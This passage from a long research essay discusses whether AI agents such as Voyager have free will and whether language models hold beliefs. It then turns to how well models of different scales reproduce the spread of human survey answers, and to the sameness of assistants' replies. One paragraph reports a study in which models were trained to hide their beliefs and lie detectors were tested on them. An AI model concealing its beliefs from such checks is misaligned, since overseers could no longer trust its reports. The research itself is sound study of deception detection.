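One could also object that the robot's route depends on whether its circuits are in state B or C, which has nothing to do with its beliefs or goals, so more than one option seems open only because the description leaves out the circuits. List replies that people are in the same position. We explain Keller's vote without mentioning her neurons, and the explanation is no worse for that. The reply is fair, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants free will to mean more than this, whether in robots or in people.

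The second and third conditions also seem to conflict, because if the robot's beliefs and goals leave its route open, they can't fully control it. List can avoid this conflict by applying the conditions at different times. The robot's options are open before it settles on a route, and it has control if the intention it then forms determines where it goes.

### Predictable choices and a chess program

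List disagrees with writers who think that free will requires unpredictability. He gives his dislike of alcohol as an example. His friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still chooses the drink. Keller's opposition to the ban is predictable too, because she has reasons for it. On this view, raising a model's temperature makes its answers less predictable but doesn't make the model freer.

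A chess program fails List's test, although it considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best. We can explain it equally well without mentioning choice, as a fixed rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board. A thermostat is likewise easy to explain as a switch, although one could say that it "believes" the room is cold. List concludes that we should ascribe free will to a system only when explaining it as a chooser is clearly better than explaining it in other ways.

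The case for excluding the chess program is weaker than the case for excluding the thermostat. Nobody could write out the program's rule as a table of every position, so in practice we have to say that it makes the move with the highest score, which brings the goal back in. List mentions this objection in a footnote. A language model at temperature zero also follows a fixed rule, which assigns a next token to each text. If being describable as a fixed rule excludes the chess program, it should exclude the model too, unless explanations that avoid beliefs and goals work much less well for the model. List accepts that the verdict could change for a system so complex that such explanations become practically infeasible. But what is infeasible depends partly on our tools, so a machine could lose its free will because somebody found a better way to study it, which would be an odd result.

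### An explorer and an assassin

List sets out criteria but doesn't claim that any current system meets them. Martela, who works at Aalto University in Finland, claims that some do. In the abstract of his 2025 paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he considers two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an assassin drone that he made up. He argues that the only viable way to explain either is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he thinks the two cases apply broadly to current agents that use language models.

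Minecraft has no set goal, and players explore, gather materials and make tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe how their agent does this with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's surroundings, possessions and earlier successes and failures, and proposes a task.
2. It writes a short program to carry out the task, and the game returns messages about what happened.
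3. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is done and, if not, suggests how to do it.
4. Programs that work go into a library for later use. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It was the only one to make a diamond tool, which it did in one run out of three.

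The intentional stance works well on Voyager. If it is in a desert, you can expect it to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. GPT-4 once wrote a program to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game. The game returned an error, and the next program made a wooden axe. It is natural to say that Voyager wanted an axe, had a false belief about acacia and corrected it.

But Wang and colleagues explain the same recovery from the design stance. The error message went into the next prompt, and GPT-4 rewrote the program. This better explains why Voyager can recover from mistakes at all, while attributing goals to Voyager makes it easier to predict what it will try next. So the intentional stance is useful here, but Martela is wrong to call it the only viable one.

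The researchers gave Voyager its overall goal, to discover as many different things as possible, by writing it into the prompt. Voyager can still meet List's conditions, which don't specify where goals must come from. If it does choose, its choices depend little on random draws, since Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for everything except the choice of tasks, where they set it to 0.1.

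Spitenik is weaker evidence because it is an imaginary drone, and its inventor decides how it behaves. The example can show what follows if a drone meets the three conditions, but an engineer would still have to find out whether any real drone meets them.

Martela says that these agents have "functional" free will, meaning that observers need to assume free will to understand and predict them. He doesn't claim that they have "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. But List objects that this distinction makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so no fuller, physical kind exists.

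Neither List nor Martela thinks free will is enough for moral responsibility. List says responsibility also requires moral thinking, and considers it plausible that great apes have free will without it. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela compares an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner remains responsible.

### Models that contradict themselves

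An agent acts on beliefs, and language models often seem to have no stable ones. A model may recommend a medical test when the question mentions the harm of missing a disease, but advise against the test when the question presents the choice as a bet with the same odds. If a model's answers depend on the wording, it is hard to say what it believes.

Some critics go further and say that a system that only predicts the next token can't have beliefs at all. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a system to an investor who cares only about profit. She needs beliefs about companies to make money, so nobody would conclude from her single goal that she has none. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text. They also describe circumstances in which tracking the truth doesn't help, and conclude that whether models have beliefs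 is largely an empirical question.

Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments show how hard the question is to answer. They trained probes on the model LLaMA 30b to give opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, hoping that this would reveal which of the two the model took to be true. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent, when guessing would give 50, and most of the probes had learned to detect the word "not" or something like it. Even an accurate probe might not find a belief, because a belief has to be something that the system itself uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can make good forecasts by reversing his uncle's, but the reversed forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them.

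In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) looks at behaviour instead. She sets the temperature to zero, presents a model with moral dilemmas, and then adds a personal relationship or social pressure. If the model adjusts its judgement, she counts this as responsiveness to reasons, which many compatibilists consider the core of free will. But responding to reasons also requires keeping the same judgement when nothing relevant has changed, and a model that changed its judgement with every change of wording would pass this test too.

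Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test for this. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, who the hidden werewolf is in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide. They then inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it could predict the other answers.

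The decisions came in matching sets. Suppose a model assigns a 25 per cent chance to a patient having kidney disease. If missing a case is r times as bad as testing a healthy person, the model should recommend a test when the chance is above 1/(r + 1). When r is 4, the threshold is 20 per cent, so the model should recommend the test and accept a bet on the disease that wins four points or loses one. When r is 2, the threshold is 33 per cent, so it should recommend against the test and refuse a bet that wins two points or loses one.

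The most capable models came close to this pattern. The inferred belief correctly ranked their other answers in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. It also predicted answers to kinds of decision the researchers had not used to fit their formula. Weaker models were less predictable and often required better odds when the decision was presented as a bet. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise found that larger models more often pass consistency checks on their stated beliefs.

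These results answer much of the objection from contradictions, which applied more to earlier models. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. The tests also cover only half of what List means by agency. The researchers gave the models their goals by stating the costs and payoffs in the prompts, so the results show little about whether a model has stable goals of its own.

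Researchers also can't yet confirm a model's beliefs from the inside. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hide what they believed and tried four kinds of lie detector on them. Only a program that read the models' written reasoning remained strong. It scored 0.82, partly because Cooney's way of verifying the hidden beliefs favoured those that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

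### The network, the character and the agent

Anyone who says that a machine chooses has to say what does the choosing. List says it would be the whole system the computer runs, not the computer itself, just as a person, rather than her brain, chooses. That rules out the hardware but leaves several candidates.

On this view, the trained network is a poor candidate for a system that chooses, because it can voice characters with opposite aims and no single set of goals predicts what it will write. Its output is much easier to predict once you know which character is speaking. The Assistant, for example, will probably refuse to help with a burglary however you word the request, and the best short explanation is that it believes burglary is harmful and doesn't want to help.

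It is hard to say that the character is what chooses, because the intentional stance also works on people in novels. Readers predict Sherlock Holmes from his beliefs and goals, but Arthur Conan Doyle made the decisions. List's third condition helps distinguish the Assistant from Holmes. Holmes's intentions aren't states of anything that produces the text, while the Assistant's might be. The Assistant would have a better claim to choose than Holmes has if changing the network state that represents its aim changed the reply as a change of aim should.

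The Assistant takes part in many conversations at once, so it also matters whether it is one chooser or many. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, would be a mind. They think the best candidates are the running instance of the model, a persona within one instance, and a persona of the model as a whole.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer could still use one run to predict an answer in another, though usually less well than within the same run. So copies of a model share many beliefs, but a copy can also form new ones during a conversation.

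The case for choice is stronger for an agent with memory and tools, because it pursues tasks over time and its past successes affect what it does next. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes one such system, Voyager, as three agents, including one that decides on the next task and a critic that checks the results. List thinks that companies can be agents too, even though different people within them make plans and check the work. By that reasoning, Voyager as a whole makes the choices, and GPT-4's role is similar to that of a company's staff.

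The case for free will is weaker for a plain chat model, which keeps no goals between conversations unless someone gives it a memory, and does nothing until it receives a message. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that machines of this kind act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also doubts that language models are agents in the fuller sense, in which things can be "up to" an agent. List replies that a system might have free will only while it is active, like an animal that hibernates between periods of activity.

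If List is right, whether a model chooses can vary from one reply to the next. Beliefs and goals give a good explanation of the Assistant's refusal to help a burglar. But if a model's answers about the high street vary as the townspeople's do, and nothing in its apparent beliefs or goals accounts for the differences, a probability distribution explains them better. The fact that a model reproduces a town's opinions well may therefore be little reason to regard it as choosing.

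### Is usefulness too cheap a test?

We often describe things usefully in terms of goals they don't have. Gardeners say that roots look for water, and traders say that the market is nervous. If usefulness were enough, roots and markets would count as choosers. List therefore requires more than usefulness, but how much more varies. In the 2024 preprint of *Can AI systems have free will?*, he requires that seeing a system as a chooser be "explanatorily indispensable". In the 2025 version, he requires "good explanatory reasons", and when he discusses the chess program, he requires an explanation that is clearly superior to the alternatives. We have good reasons to see Voyager as a chooser, but Wang and colleagues' own account of it casts doubt on whether doing so is indispensable.

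The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that language models differ from ordinary tools. Ascribing beliefs to a hammer adds nothing to what we know about it, but the design and physical stances are not enough to predict a model whose output is practically indistinguishable from a person's.

That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive only because people who can't drive seldom get one. But developers train language models to continue text by people who have beliefs and goals, so a description in terms of beliefs and goals would fit a model's output even if nothing in the model had any.

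Defenders can answer that imitation this good probably requires real choice. Levinstein and Herrmann's example of an investor shows how that could be so, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue against the rival suggestion that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything models do. But obtaining an axe in a game that rejects faulty programs is better evidence of choice than talking fluently about wanting one, because any model of human text should be able to talk that way, while obtaining the axe also requires plans that fit the game. List's test will be most convincing when applied to agents that succeed in unfamiliar surroundings and change their plans when their information changes.

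Keshet denies that even this would be choosing. He and List disagree partly about what the word means. List accepts that a system could have free will without being conscious. Someone who thinks that feeling torn between two options is part of choosing won't accept any number of successful predictions as evidence that a system chooses.

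## Whether fidelity to human answers rises with scale

If enough human text yields human variety, larger models trained on more text should answer more like people. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) ran the first test of this prediction on a set of models that differ only in scale. Fidelity rose on most of their tasks, though whether a model chooses anything doesn't depend on how closely its answers match a population's. Their forecasts of how far fidelity will rise are less certain, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of more text from the effect of a larger network.

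### Eighty-five models of one design

The 85 models come from an earlier study, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025). They share the same design, were trained on the same collection of English web text, and range from 200 million to 12 billion parameters. Each had a fixed training budget of between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A budget of 10²⁰ operations is therefore enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens of text, or one with 2 billion parameters on about 8 billion tokens. Held and colleagues tried several such combinations at each budget, and Ziems and colleagues fitted their trends to the best ones. Model size and the amount of text rise together along these trends.

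Ziems and colleagues gave the models three tasks:

- The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their values. The prompt describes a group by seven traits, such as country, age and education, and then asks, for instance, how important family is. The researchers compare the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of real respondents from that group, using KL divergence.
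- Psych-101 is a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. In a typical one, a participant repeatedly presses one of four keys and wins a different number of points each time. The model receives the record so far and predicts the next key.
- Americans' Changing Lives is a study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model might learn that someone talked on the telephone two or three times a week in 1994 and once a day in 2011, and it has to predict the answer for 2019.

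Only the World Values Survey task addresses the population question directly. In the other two tasks, the model predicts what one person did next.

On all three tasks, the loss fell steadily as compute rose. Compute accounted for 97 per cent of the variation between models on Psych-101, 88 per cent on Americans' Changing Lives and 85 per cent on the World Values Survey. These models were trained only on web text, so this is good evidence that a model can learn something about how opinions are distributed from such text alone. But the models are tiny. By the same estimate, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, some 360,000 times as many as the largest of them.

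### Larger models and less familiar countries

To see what larger models could offer social scientists, Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 published base models with up to 70 billion parameters, none newer than 2024. They left out assistants because post-training tends to narrow the spread of answers. The 35 models differed in training text and methods, so the researchers couldn't treat them as one series. Instead, they used a method from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto to place the models on a common scale of ability, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

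General ability predicted fidelity much better for some countries than for others. It accounted for 60 per cent of the variation between models in how well they matched Canadians, but only 8 per cent for Myanmar and 6 per cent for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues suspected that the training text caused this difference. In a sample of 1 billion tokens, the names of large Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times and those of cities in Myanmar 761 times. Across countries, the logarithm of the number of mentions correlated at 0.7 with how closely fidelity followed general ability.

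Ziems and colleagues conclude that scaling will help poorly represented populations less. They may be right, but their results for Myanmar are mixed. Among the 85 controlled models, compute accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the loss for Myanmar, so scale did help when nothing else changed. The larger models may have gained general ability from changes unrelated to Myanmar, such as more mathematics in the training text. If so, the weak link between general ability and results for Myanmar reflects what developers chose to improve as well as the limits of scale.

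Even the best of the larger models did not match the human answers closely. The lowest average divergence was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. In the town where the true shares of "yes", "no" and "not sure" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that gave them probabilities of 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03 would have a divergence of about 0.23, using natural logarithms. A model that gave each answer a third would do slightly better, at 0.20. Equal guesses would do much worse on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so the figure for India may be better than this comparison suggests.

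### Eighty-three times the compute

Ziems and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the divergence for Myanmar will approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. Their trend for Myanmar has a slope of −0.25, and the estimate assumes that every tenfold increase in compute subtracts 0.25 from the divergence. They divide 0.48 by 0.25 to get 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10 to the power of 1.92 is about 83.

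The general formula in the same paper implies something else:

log L ≈ β log C + α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, β is the slope and α is a constant. In this power law, a slope of −0.25 means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the divergence by about 0.56. With 83 times the compute, a divergence of 0.48 falls to about 0.16. The table compares the two readings.

| Increase in compute | Divergence if the trend is a straight line | Divergence if it is a power law |
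|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |

The paper therefore uses a power law in its formula and a straight line in its forecast. The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because a divergence is never negative. Held and colleagues also fitted power laws when they studied the same models. If −0.25 is a power-law exponent, halving the divergence takes 16 times the compute, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 8,500 times as much.

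Another weakness of both readings is that they take the slope from the small controlled models but the starting value of 0.48 from a larger model that another developer trained on different text. Training Yi 1.5 34B, one of the larger models, took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7,000 times the top of the range in which Ziems and colleagues measured the slope. They point out that Held has accurately predicted the loss of a model 300 times beyond the runs he had fitted, but he was extrapolating from his own group's models. They also advise treating their forecasts as rough magnitudes.

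Small survey samples also limit how closely a model can match the data. Ziems and colleagues accept groups with as few as 30 respondents. On a question with four options, chance alone makes the answers of 30 people diverge from those of their whole group by about (4 − 1)/(2 × 30), or 0.05, so even a perfect model would show about that much divergence.

The forecast for Americans' Changing Lives is much less optimistic. Yi 1.5 34B predicted 65 per cent of answers correctly, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times the compute. If the model and its training text grew by the same factor, the text would have to grow from Yi's 3.6 trillion tokens to more than 100 trillion. Even at a loss of zero, their trend line reaches an accuracy of only about 77 per cent. They conclude that more pretraining alone won't solve this task.

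### Experiments in which size made little difference

The effect of scale varies widely between the experiments in Psych-101. Models improved most at predicting players of simple games, in which each option's rewards don't depend on the other options or drift over time. In one of these games, the best model predicted 72 per cent of choices, and Ziems and colleagues expect 90 per cent with about 40 times the compute. That estimate doesn't account for whether the players were consistent enough for anyone to predict that many of their choices.

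Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to help with about a third of the experiments. One was a game in which the rewards for different options were related, so a player could learn about several options by trying one. The controlled models' loss on it didn't fall at all with compute. In seven other experiments, accuracy improved little or not at all as loss fell. These included gambles that test people's aversion to risk and a study of how people learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

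Accuracy can be misleading because a model's probabilities can move closer to people's choices without its top guess being right more often. In the study of forgetting, compute accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the controlled models' loss, but among the larger models loss accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Some of these experiments may show that accuracy is the wrong measure for a spread of answers, rather than that scale has stopped helping.

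Ziems and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. They used 16 million tokens from Psych-101 to fine-tune seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. On two experiments where scale had already helped, the largest fine-tuned models beat the smallest. They then looked at five experiments where scale had helped little. On four of these, the largest models had no significant advantage:

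- the game with related rewards;
- the study of forgetting;
- the gambles;
- an experiment that varied how similar successive tasks were.

On the fifth, which examined whether people who discount future rewards explore less, larger models did better after fine-tuning. Ziems and colleagues suggest the participants differed from the people represented in the models' web training text, and that fine-tuning corrected for this. They argue that scale alone isn't enough on the other four because people rely on shortcuts the models don't use.

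These comparisons are between large and small models after fine-tuning, so they don't show that fine-tuning was useless. Size may also still matter for these experiments. On the game with related rewards, general ability accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in loss among the larger published models, and the more able ones did better. The flat trend among the small models may end above the range of sizes that Ziems and colleagues could control.

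### Twenty datasets and one score

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested a wider range of models and tasks. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. They then tested 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Their score compares a model with a guesser who gives every option the same probability:

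score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal guesser's distance from people)

Distance here is total variation distance, and the denominator is an average over each dataset. A perfect match scores 100 and equal guessing scores 0. If the town were the only test, equal guessing would have a distance of 0.27. The model at temperature 0.5 has a distance of 0.18 and would score about 32, while always answering "yes" would score −50.

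Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the best score, at 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.90. Ten models scored below zero. Developers have since released much more capable models, so 40.80 shows only what models could do in early 2025.

Within families of models, each doubling in the number of parameters tended to add a roughly constant number of points to the score. Between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the score rose from 12.27 to 13.34 for the base models and from 23.76 to 27.61 for the instruction-tuned ones, which had further training to follow instructions. At that rate, a doubling adds about one point for the base models and three for the instruction-tuned ones. Factors other than size also matter, since Llama 3.1 405B scored only 28.40 after instruction tuning, although it is more than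 five times as large as the biggest Qwen2.5.

Hu and colleagues measured base and instruction-tuned models differently, so the base models' low scores count less than they seem to against the view that pretraining yields human variety. For base models, they used the probability the model assigned to each option. They asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, because this gave better results. As Grief-Albert and colleagues found, a model can describe a spread of opinion much better than it reproduces it in its own replies. The highest SimBench scores therefore show that large assistants estimate how people answer fairly well, but not that the assistants' own replies vary as people's do.

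Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. An average over many questions can therefore improve even if a model gets worse at the questions people disagree on most.

Reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11 when it was told to think step by step. With more reasoning effort, o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99. Hu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match people's quick judgements. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that models matched stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the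 best models often did worse than a guess that gave every answer equal probability on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, and on ratings of jokes.

Models also matched whole populations better than particular groups within them. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed strongly, then named one trait of the group in the prompt. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when the trait was religiosity and 1.2 points when it was gender.

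SimBench and all the tasks that Ziems and colleagues used are multiple choice. This format allows exact comparisons, but respondents don't have to think of their own answers. If an interviewer asked Keller an open question about the high street, she might propose letting vans in until nine o'clock, an option no pollster had listed. We can't tell from higher scores on these tests whether larger models would make as many different proposals as the townspeople do.

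### Adding records of behaviour

Researchers can also keep a model's size fixed and change what it learns from. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 62 public datasets of human behaviour, with about 10 billion tokens in total, including online discussions, film dialogue, shopping records and psychology experiments. When a conversation had no information about the speaker, a program added a description of the speaker's character and goals from the first 60 per cent of the conversation.

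Zhou and colleagues further trained three Qwen3 base models on this collection, then measured how well they predicted what people had written in records set aside for testing. They report perplexity, which rises with the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if 12 tokens were equally likely.

| Parameters | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|
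| 0.6 billion | 17.43 | 7.35 |
| 4 billion | 12.00 | 5.28 |
| 8 billion | 12.54 | 4.95 |

After training on the new data, the smallest model predicted people better than the largest model did without it. The data reduced the smallest model's loss (the natural logarithm of its perplexity) by 0.86. Increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters without the data reduced loss by only 0.33. On 23 tests of how well a model simulates people, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 26.9 to 41.1 with the new data alone.

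Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity, because the test records come from the same 62 sources as the training data. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, since the match to human behaviour got worse as Zhou and colleagues replaced more of the behavioural data with ordinary training examples for assistants. They also trained separate copies of the smallest model on one kind of behaviour each, such as conversation or role play. Each copy predicted the other kinds less well than the copies trained on them did, with perplexity typically 1.5 to 2.7 times as high.

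Fine-tuning a model on data from social science studies can make the spread of its answers more like that of people's. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way, whose predictions matched human response distributions 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's. Training on some conditions of an experiment also improved predictions for conditions left out of the training data. These results support Anthis and colleagues' proposal to train models on data from experiments.

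The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by fine-tuning Llama on Psych-101, a dataset of 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur on SimBench to see whether its training carried over to other tasks. It scored 8.54, better than its base model but about half the 16.56 of a Llama model with ordinary instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned model did well where people agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to reproduce disagreement.

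Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues responded to Centaur in a 2025 paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Ziems and colleagues cite it to support the point that language models often violate the cognitive limits on human behaviour. For example, someone playing a long game forgets many of the early results, while a model has the whole record in its input. A model could still learn to predict the choices that result from forgetting, much as the actress predicts drunks while sober. But accurate predictions alone don't explain why people choose as they do, which is what a psychologist wants to know.

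### More text or a larger network

The claim about human variety is about text, so the most direct test would add text and change nothing else. The trends that Ziems and colleagues found can't isolate the effect of text, because the models grow along with it. SimBench compares models by parameter count, and OdysSim changes the kind of text.

Held and colleagues varied model size and the amount of text both together and separately. They measured how well models predicted written English from different countries, and compared each country's loss with that of the United States. When model and text grew together, the gap narrowed for Canada and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Countries with more English speakers online generally gained more from scale. Increasing only model size changed the gaps in similar ways. But when they kept the network at 40 million parameters and added text, the loss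 fell for every country while the relative gaps hardly changed.

In this experiment, more text improved the model's predictions for every group, but the groups it predicted worst did not catch up. This counts against the idea that more text alone will even out the differences between well and poorly represented groups. The result isn't decisive, because a 40-million-parameter network may be too small to learn from the rarer material in the extra text. Predicting Nigerian prose is also a different task from answering a survey as Nigerians would.

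The added text also came from the same collection as the rest, so the mix of writers stayed roughly the same. A corpus can double because twice as many people contributed or because the same people wrote twice as much, and the number of tokens is the same either way. To test whether writing by enough people yields human variety, someone would have to hold the network and the number of tokens fixed and vary how many people wrote the text and who they were.

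## Why assistants' answers vary less than people's

Training on text from more people helps a pollster only if the finished assistant's answers vary as much as those people's do. On very simple questions, they usually vary less. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 95 per cent of the answers were "oak".

### Oak, hammer, serendipity

The October 2026 version of the census covers models from more than twenty developers, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Parikh used 96 prompts of this kind and ran each one eight times on every model. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. "Hammer" made up 95 per cent of the answers for tools, and "rose" 92 per cent for flowers. When the prompt was only to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers (372 of 816) were "serendipity", and the next most common word, "apple", came up 44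 times. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23 per cent.

When Parikh removed the one-word limit, 95 per cent of the longer replies still named an oak first, so the limit didn't cause the lack of variety. Models that avoid the favourite answer also tend to agree on a substitute. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 per cent of the time.

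Parikh scores each answer by how surprising it is, given what the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of different answers in the whole pool. For "Pick a word", V is 122. For a model that answered "serendipity" in all eight runs, the other models gave that word 364 times in 808 answers, so the fraction is 365/930, or 0.39, and the surprisal is 1.35 bits. A word that no other model gave has a fraction of 1/930 and a surprisal of 9.86 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

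A model's overall score is the average for all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.00 bits, and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.41. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest, at 5.30, partly because it gave some wrong answers, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. The score measures how much a model's answers differ from other models' answers, not how much they vary between runs. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models say cheddar.

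### What people say first

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories, because psychologists had asked American students to list examples and recorded which one each student gave first. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Only 31 per cent of the students said "oak". For fruit, 14 per cent of the students said "orange", which the models gave 3 times in 828 answers.

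One of the two exceptions was marginal. The other was countries, where 66 per cent of the students named their own, the United States. The models named the United States twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others, so their answers were more varied than the students' but not more like them.

Pooling eight runs of each model mixes variation within models with variation between them, so Parikh also counted each model once, by its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' answers were about as varied as 2.2 equally common answers would be, and the students' as varied as 8.9. The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote whole lists while the models gave one word. The students also answered in about 2004 and were a narrow group. A broader sample would probably vary more, which would widen the gap.

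The models' favourite answers are usually not the most common words. Parikh checked them against a database of word frequencies, and the favourite was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models gave it in only 4 of 828 answers when naming a vegetable. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, their favourites would have made up 12 per cent of answers on average instead of 63.

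This rules out the simplest explanation, but the training text could still be the cause. People may well write "oak" after a request for a tree far more often than the word's overall frequency suggests.

### Rivers of time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied longer replies. They had each model reply 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, and reported results for 25 models in detail. A program scored the similarity in content of each pair of replies, from close to 0 for unrelated replies to close to 1 for replies with nearly the same content. The average similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

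Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When they plotted 1,250 replies from 25 models in two dimensions, the replies formed two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They generated 750 metaphors about time with 15 models and also obtained 2,150 of the original team's replies. In their own data, a two-dimensional plot preserved at most 41 per cent of the variation, so it could easily make replies look more tightly grouped than they were. They then had a model label what each reply compared time to. Of the original replies, 90.2 per cent compared it to a river, 4.5 per cent to a thief and 3.3 per cent to weaving, so there was one dominant group with many small ones around it. Time was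 also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the clusters, and they don't deny that the replies are concentrated. But their correction implies less variety, because nine out of ten replies sharing one idea is more concentrated than two clusters of similar size would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the similarity scores matters more. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues compared replies to different requests and found a similarity of about 0.11. But a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen would differ whoever wrote them, because their subjects differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. A high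 score can therefore mean little more than that two replies share a subject and style. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* cautions that its reference pairs are not a matched baseline.

Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and if nine in ten people would do so when asked, the models are reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three prompts but dropped the replies because they suspected language models had written most of them.

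Part of the original finding still holds. Pairs of replies to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 between replies from the same model, which is close to the original result even though most of the models they tested were newer.

### Thirteen languages and a human baseline

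Answers written by volunteers provide some of the missing comparison. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used 390 requests in 13 languages, each answered by about three people, and generated replies with 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 0.857 |
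| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

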